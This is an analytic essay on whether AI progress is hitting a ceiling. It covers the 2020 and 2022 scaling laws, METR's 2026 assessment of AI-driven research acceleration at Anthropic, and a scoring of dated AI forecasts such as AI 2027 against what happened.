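In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p to the word fragment that comes next, its loss on that fragment is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. The model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text.

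When the researchers chose the model's size well and had enough text, loss fell as a power of the computation K:

L = (K₀ / K)^0.05

K₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times the computation cuts it by 21%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation.

Diminishing returns were therefore part of scaling from the start. After a tenfold increase in computation, each extra unit lowers the loss by only about an eleventh as much as before. Companies went ahead because the gains were predictable. The line stayed straight over so many orders of magnitude that a developer could estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it. So diminishing returns are little evidence of a wall. A wall would mean that loss had stopped falling as fast as the formula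 predicts, or that abilities had stopped improving as loss fell.

Kaplan's team accepted that the line had to flatten somewhere, since loss can't reach zero. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the floor in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula puts it at 1.69 and the loss of their own model, Chinchilla, at about 1.94, so more training could remove at most 0.25. Ten times the computation, divided well between a bigger model and more text, would cut that 0.25 by about 30%, and the total loss by only 4%.

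A model's error in predicting other people's text has a floor, because text is partly unpredictable. No reader can know, for example, what a novelist will call the next character. A model that had reached this floor could still get better at proving theorems or repairing software.

Loss is also an average over the whole text, while ability often depends on a few places in it. Suppose a proof is 1,000 fragments long and depends on one unusual step. If a better model raises the probability of that step from 1% to 90% and predicts the rest exactly as before, its average loss on the proof falls by only 0.0045. That change would be too small to notice on a chart of loss, but the model now usually takes a step it used to miss. Conversely, a model can lower its loss by memorising more football results without becoming more useful for anything else. Post-training can also make a model far more useful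 without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

### What could run out

Text is the most discussed shortage. Hoffmann's results suggest that developers should increase the amount of text with the square root of computation, so a hundred times the computation calls for ten times the text. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. That same year, researchers at Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, 20 times as much, which would be enough for 400 times the computation. Developers can extend the supply by repeating good text, having models write more, or using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

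Electricity and chips set a looser limit, at least for this decade. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 a company could do a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Paying for it would be harder. If a run costs $1 billion and developers want ten times as much computing power every two years, a run would cost $1 trillion after six years, although cheaper chips would delay that. Revenue has grown quickly enough to help, though it can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026.

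### The walls of 2022 and 2024

In his March 2022 article for *Nautilus*, Marcus wrote that the scaling laws were observations over a limited range, with no guarantee that they would continue, and that they tracked how well models predict words, not comprehension, which was what the field lacked. Both points are correct, and the second is much the same as the gap between loss and ability described above. His headline implied that the limit was close, but neither point supported that, and GPT-4 came out a year later.

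The claims made in November 2024 were better supported because they came from people inside the companies. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees doubted it was reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported that a forthcoming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had outperformed its predecessor, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

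Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a research conference that data was the fossil fuel of AI and that pretraining as people knew it would end. His company was pursuing a different approach, so he had a reason to say this. But he had also been one of the strongest believers in scaling, which made the admission more telling. Altman posted that there was no wall.

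Sutskever told Reuters that everyone was looking for the next thing to scale, not that progress had reached a ceiling. OpenAI had arguably found the next thing already, having released o1-preview two months earlier.

Orion became GPT-4.5, the model that users met with a shrug. Karpathy put its pretraining computation at roughly ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI's launch results show what the extra size achieved, and what a small reasoning model achieved without it:

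| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by a wide margin on both tests, so pretraining still worked, but it had become poor value for this kind of problem. OpenAI charged developers nearly 70 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to o3-mini.

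Later in 2025 Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training computation than GPT-4.5. OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, so the estimate rests on indirect evidence. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning was producing more improvement per dollar, and OpenAI could do more of it, sooner, on a smaller model. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, as Altman's account of it implied. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the pattern, and the size of Astra's training run suggests it did.

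### Newport's argument, a year on

Two weeks after GPT-5's launch, the computer scientist Cal Newport connected these events in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a blog post based on his *New Yorker* article. He argues that scaling up pretraining produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that companies turned to post-training when this stopped producing such large gains. He thinks post-training improves models only at particular kinds of task, and compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his account, scores on specific benchmarks kept rising, but the large gains in practical ability had ended. Marcus told Newport that he didn't hear many companies saying 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models.

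Newport described the change of method accurately, but his expectation that post-training would bring only incremental improvement has not held up well. The highest ECI score has risen by more than 20 points since GPT-5, about as much as it rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The speed-up Epoch AI found came with reasoning models, which Newport treated as tuned-up versions of older models.

Newport's claim that the gains would be narrow is better supported. The business-school cases and the votes on Arena fit it, although the sixfold gain on freelance projects counts against it. The gains from post-training seem to have spread further than he expected, though unevenly.

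There is also reason to expect progress from post-training to slow, even if its gains are broad. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that the growth of METR's horizons would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. If a company spends 99 units on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, raising the latter to 10 adds only 9% to the total. Raising it to 100 nearly doubles the total, and raising it to 1,000 multiplies the original total by 11. The early increases add little because spending on reinforcement learning starts so low, but after that it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

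The logic is sound, but METR's November update showed no such slowdown. The prediction still has 2027 to come true.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders mostly have to guess at what developers know about their own returns to training. METR tried to narrow that gap with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half METR staff working full time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

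thezvi reproduces METR's list of what it saw. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used in training, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, surveys of staff, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic refused information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

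The estimate depends on choices made in the analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Evidence of a ceiling would require a value below 1, and none of the alternatives produced one.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Either way, the frontier as a whole did not slow down.

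METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on adding computation. It is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. If Anthropic's training computation kept growing at its old rate while the index rose 1.9 times as fast, each tenfold increase in computation came with nearly twice the gain. A developer approaching the limit of its methods should see that gain shrink. The extra gain presumably came from better methods, so it doesn't show that computation alone now brings larger returns than the 2020 power law predicts.

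METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of today's acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. AI mostly assists human researchers and can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

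Finally, METR looked for anything likely to hold back progress over the next 12 months, including limits on data, new algorithms, and computation for training and experiments. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it is not confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. This may be the report's most important finding for the theoretical case for a ceiling, but readers can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

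### How much of the acceleration is real

A company that starts behind and catches up will show rapid growth even if the frontier advances at a steady pace. METR mentions that Anthropic's growth up to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In a rough check using Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best released model gained about 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 14 a year, close to the pace of the whole frontier. Against a pace of 15 a year, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall only to about 1.8.

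The same scores also suggest that progress has sped up. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a little over half a year after Opus 4.5, and scored about 12 points more. That is roughly 22 points a year, or 1.6 times the earlier pace. Fable 5's score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the ratio could be from 1.2 to 2.1. This comparison uses only two gaps between three models, but it doesn't require access to Anthropic's files.

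The tests are a more serious limitation. According to AP, METR warned that the acceleration might be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work could have sped up less or not at all. But according to the German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, growth on Anthropic's index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

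Rising spending is another possible cause, which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano have raised. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but companies also use a great deal of computation on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computation for testing their ideas. He borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

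software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If labour and computation both double, progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%, so AI that doubles effective labour accounts for less than half of the increase. Tadepalli finds that, after allowing for the extra computation, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

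His correction changes the explanation for the acceleration but not the finding that it occurred. If much of the speed-up depends on buying more computation for experiments, though, it will fade when funding declines.

Anthropic's staff credit AI with far larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. By Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour would make progress almost four times as fast, even with no extra computation. METR found about half that.

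The self-reports are therefore probably exaggerated, or they describe parts of the job that weren't holding research back. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer, but says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

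### Evidence that readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal, but not the evidence itself. McCandlish, who helped to discover the scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

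That reason is sensible, but McCandlish also said he wanted to protect commercial secrets, and a company with that motive would give the same reason. Readers have to trust METR on much of this. METR has some incentive to stay on good terms with the companies that give it access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

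Anthropic's earlier public reporting doesn't fit the suspicion that it wanted to look fast because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

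METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

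### Models behind closed doors

Anthropic's index includes models that the company's customers have never used. The Indian Express lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out in thezvi that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still describe the record as one jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after.

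Most people could not use Claude Mythos Preview either, and Anthropic's staff had it before the selected organisations did. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted its index gain over the two-months-older Claude Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of METR's time horizon. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that implies a 50% time horizon of about 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. Nobody has confirmed this figure, because METR's tasks don't extend that far. Still, anyone who judged Anthropic in April by the models on general sale would have missed a large advance.

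For part of the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it considered unsafe to release.

Holding models back distorts the public trend only when the delay changes. If every model comes out three months after it is finished, the public sees the true pace three months late. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, the public sees nine months of progress in twelve, and steady improvement looks a quarter slower than it is. Anthropic's pause on releasing advanced models could have this effect in early 2027. When a company shortens the delay again, progress looks faster than it is.

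Unreleased models can also make progress look better than it is. A company that trains an expensive model and gets little for its money may never release it, and the public record then contains only the successes. Claude 3.5 Opus may have been such a model, since Anthropic never released it and its next Opus was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. But the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in December 2024 that the model had turned out well and that Anthropic had used it privately to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei denied the following month that any larger model was involved in training Sonnet.

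## Forecasts compared with what happened

If growth in capability had slowed, forecasts that extended the earlier trend should have turned out too high. Checking this requires forecasts that were written down and dated, because people revise their remembered expectations without noticing, as many did with their memories of GPT-4.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a date, a fixed measure and a stated probability or median. A median forecast of 12.7% for the best score on a particular test on 30 June 2022 meets all three requirements, while "AI is hitting a wall" meets none.

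For yes-or-no questions, a common penalty is the Brier score:

penalty = (p − o)²

The penalty for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 50% always receives a penalty of 0.25, while a forecast of 90% receives 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Exaggerating raises the expected penalty. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the question asks for a quantity, the forecaster gives a median and a range, and a good forecaster's 90% ranges contain the outcome about nine times in ten.

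A wrong forecast is weaker evidence about a ceiling than it seems, because the error measures progress against someone's expectation rather than against past progress. Someone who expected progress to stop will have forecast too little even if it slows, and someone who expected it to accelerate sharply will have forecast too much even if it continues at the same pace.

### Forecasts that were too low

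In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's group offered prizes to professional forecasters for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Models improved slightly faster than predicted at recognising actions in videos, but more slowly at resisting images altered to fool them.

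The MATH miss looked worse because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, but the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly optimistic. The contest's website also limited how wide a range people could enter, but that can't fully explain the miss. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, to predict MATH scores without that limit, and the team gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% in 2026. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that he and other experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress, so he had begun to register his own forecasts.

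The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups argued for four months, but neither persuaded the other much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four events that later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

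| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, weeks before many people took the launch of GPT-5 as a sign that progress was stalling. On the gold-medal question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The four misses shouldn't count as four separate surprises, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them.

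The forecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all subjects, 38 questions had known answers, and on those, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Experts' forecasts were still too low three years later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the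 Future of AI Research*.

Five years of expected progress came in a few weeks, but on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out. The experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast was clearly too low, but only by about three problems. No earlier model had solved more than one, although the four leading models had solved three different problems between them. The problems also change over time, so the next set could be harder.

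### The forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey of 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. The survey covers a whole set of questions, so it is a better check than the examples above, which could give the impression that forecasters always underestimate AI. The starting scores include o3's results where available.

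| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

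Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group was optimistic about the pace of AI. Benchmark scores rose about as fast as the group had predicted in the year when people talked most about AI progress hitting a wall.

SWE-bench Verified was the exception, possibly in part because the test was faulty. OpenAI's audit found enough defective checks to artificially cap scores near 84%, below the median forecast. Epoch AI's article expressed doubt that faults had held scores down, but it assumed that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty.

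The revenue forecast was far too low. Its starting figure was out of date, but even from the true rate of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple. However, revenue shows what customers will pay for, and it could grow quickly even if models did not improve.

### Forecasts that were too high

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought progress might be much faster than it turned out to be. He could imagine models reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours by the figures then available. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, Greenblatt (2025) cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and his probability that it would do so by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

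He had called the eight-hour horizon plausible rather than likely, so no one can score the forecast exactly. By his estimate, progress had sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. That was faster than the old trend but slower than the path he had considered plausible.

After GPT-5, Greenblatt predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer suite, that pace gives just under ten hours by April 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, at 16 hours or more, so his forecast has been too low so far. His forecast for AI's effect on research has also been too low. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic is about 2.

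*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. Because it describes one path and gives no probabilities, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its speed in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). A grade of 1 means that a measure moved as fast as the scenario said, and 0.5 means half as fast. They put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026 after more data came in.

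The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Averaging the categories gives 65%, while averaging the 15 separate predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred the category average because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they thought was too many. They graded their own forecasts, which is a reason for some suspicion, but the method they preferred gave the lowest of the three scores.

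The individual grades vary widely. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace intended in the scenario's underlying model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, acknowledges that the graph contained an error.

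A grade of 65% is compatible with very fast progress, because the scenario predicted an acceleration, but it counts against the scenario's timing. Kokotajlo also overestimated the pace of progress in the 2025 survey. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, his worst result relative to other forecasters was on RE-Bench, where he predicted faster progress than occurred.

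### The November 2026 update

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since changed several times, and their dates moved later during 2025. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By August the dates were slightly earlier again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also conceded that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need.

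The biggest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimates put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning roughly one good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

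The five-month lead depends on METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. If AI causes less than half of it, as Tadepalli argues, the multiplier is at most 1.33, and the lead could disappear.

Real progress on time horizons is behind the scenario. *AI 2027* has a central trajectory that reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Reaching 120 hours would take 5.3 more doublings. At METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen in about November 2027, some eleven months late. By another measure, *AI 2027* was five months too slow.

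Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows down by much. Three weeks later Anthropic announced that it was pausing releases and had delayed its next training run. If other companies do the same, that assumption will no longer hold, and nobody will be able to score the forecast.

### The public and the experts

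In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel and members of the public when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. It published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | Median 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
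| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole year and came close to the other two forecasts. (Naam puts the same model at four hours, which would exceed all three.) A record can't fall, so the public's median is already too low. The other two will also be too low if any model released since then is even slightly better.

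The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 but differed by nine years on when models would reach a horizon of eight hours. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes only 1.4 doublings. Taken together, the public's two medians imply that the horizon doubles every seven or eight years, and even the experts' medians imply a doubling about every three years. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months after Mythos Preview, it would have passed eight hours around September 2026. At the slower pace METR has measured since 2019, it would do so around the turn of the year.

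The public, and to a lesser extent the experts, seem to have expected something like a plateau to begin almost immediately. However, the medians come from separate questions, so they may not reflect any one person's view of the future, and some respondents probably gave a round number without working out what it implied.

The public's date looks less strange as a forecast of when AI will do real work reliably. OpenAI's internal data imply that its agents' 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach eight hours in 2036. These figures are far too uncertain to support a ten-year forecast, and the question was about METR's benchmark, but someone thinking of real work could still reasonably expect a long wait.

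The public doesn't always expect slower change than experts do. In the institute's survey of late 2025, the public's median date for when there would be three companies worth $10 billion with at most five employees each was 2031, a year before the experts'. But the public's view of AI's importance changed less than that of the other groups. Asked in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. So the people who follow the subject most closely became more impressed during the same nine months in which GPT-5 disappointed many users.

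### Why dates for general AI can move later

Test scores can beat forecasts while the expected date of AGI moves further away. One reason is that the questions about AGI require several things at once. On the forecasting site Metaculus in late July 2026, the median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system". The second question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, in which it must convince judges that it is human, to score highly on MMLU and on programming problems, and to assemble a complicated model car. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates at which a system could first do each of these, the answer is at least

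T = max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄)

The best models reached high MMLU scores long ago, and another record wouldn't change T. If people start to expect the robotics to take a year longer, T becomes a year later, however well models do on the written tests.

Forecast dates can also move later just because time passes. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year. Their median wait is about 6.6 years. After a year without AGI, it is still 6.6 years, so their median forecast date has moved a year later even though their view of the technology hasn't changed.

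Horizons grew faster in 2025 than before, but not as fast as Greenblatt had thought possible, so he updated his forecast to make early dates less likely. Forecasts can also change when people lose confidence in benchmarks. Epoch AI's article contrasts Lifland, who expected AGI in about 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects it to take decades. They differ mainly over whether high benchmark scores mean that AGI is near.

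Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the institute's experts gave a median of 2050 and its superforecasters 2047. Those dates are 15 years or more after the Metaculus date, but the institute used a different standard, under which AGI must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasters also state their uncertainty in different ways. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) puts many researchers' forecasts on one chart, and some of its ranges are guesses.

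In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so good short-term forecasts don't settle who is right about these dates.

### Which forecasts people remember

People remember forecasts that were very right or very wrong. If 1,000 people each make a bold prediction with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right and seem to have unusual foresight. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says Kokotajlo became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 post that later read like a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. The post made many connected claims, so its accuracy was a real achievement. But because he became known for that success, there is still reason to expect his next forecast to do somewhat worse, as *AI 2027* did in its first year.

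The State of AI Report ends each year with about ten predictions and grades them the next year. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. Even a forecaster with a good record can be wrong. Ajeya Cotra of METR came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, but in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March her January forecast for the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative.

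Timing also biases accounts of past forecasts towards underestimates, because an early event immediately shows that a late date was wrong, while a forecast that was too optimistic fails only at its deadline. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that by late November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematicians accept the proof, the event came 14 years before the deadline, but the experts' penalty would be only 0.16 because they had thought it more likely than not.

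Anthropic's most ambitious forecast can't be judged wrong for another few months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* quotes the company's March 2025 advice to the White House to expect AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt was sceptical of the forecast.
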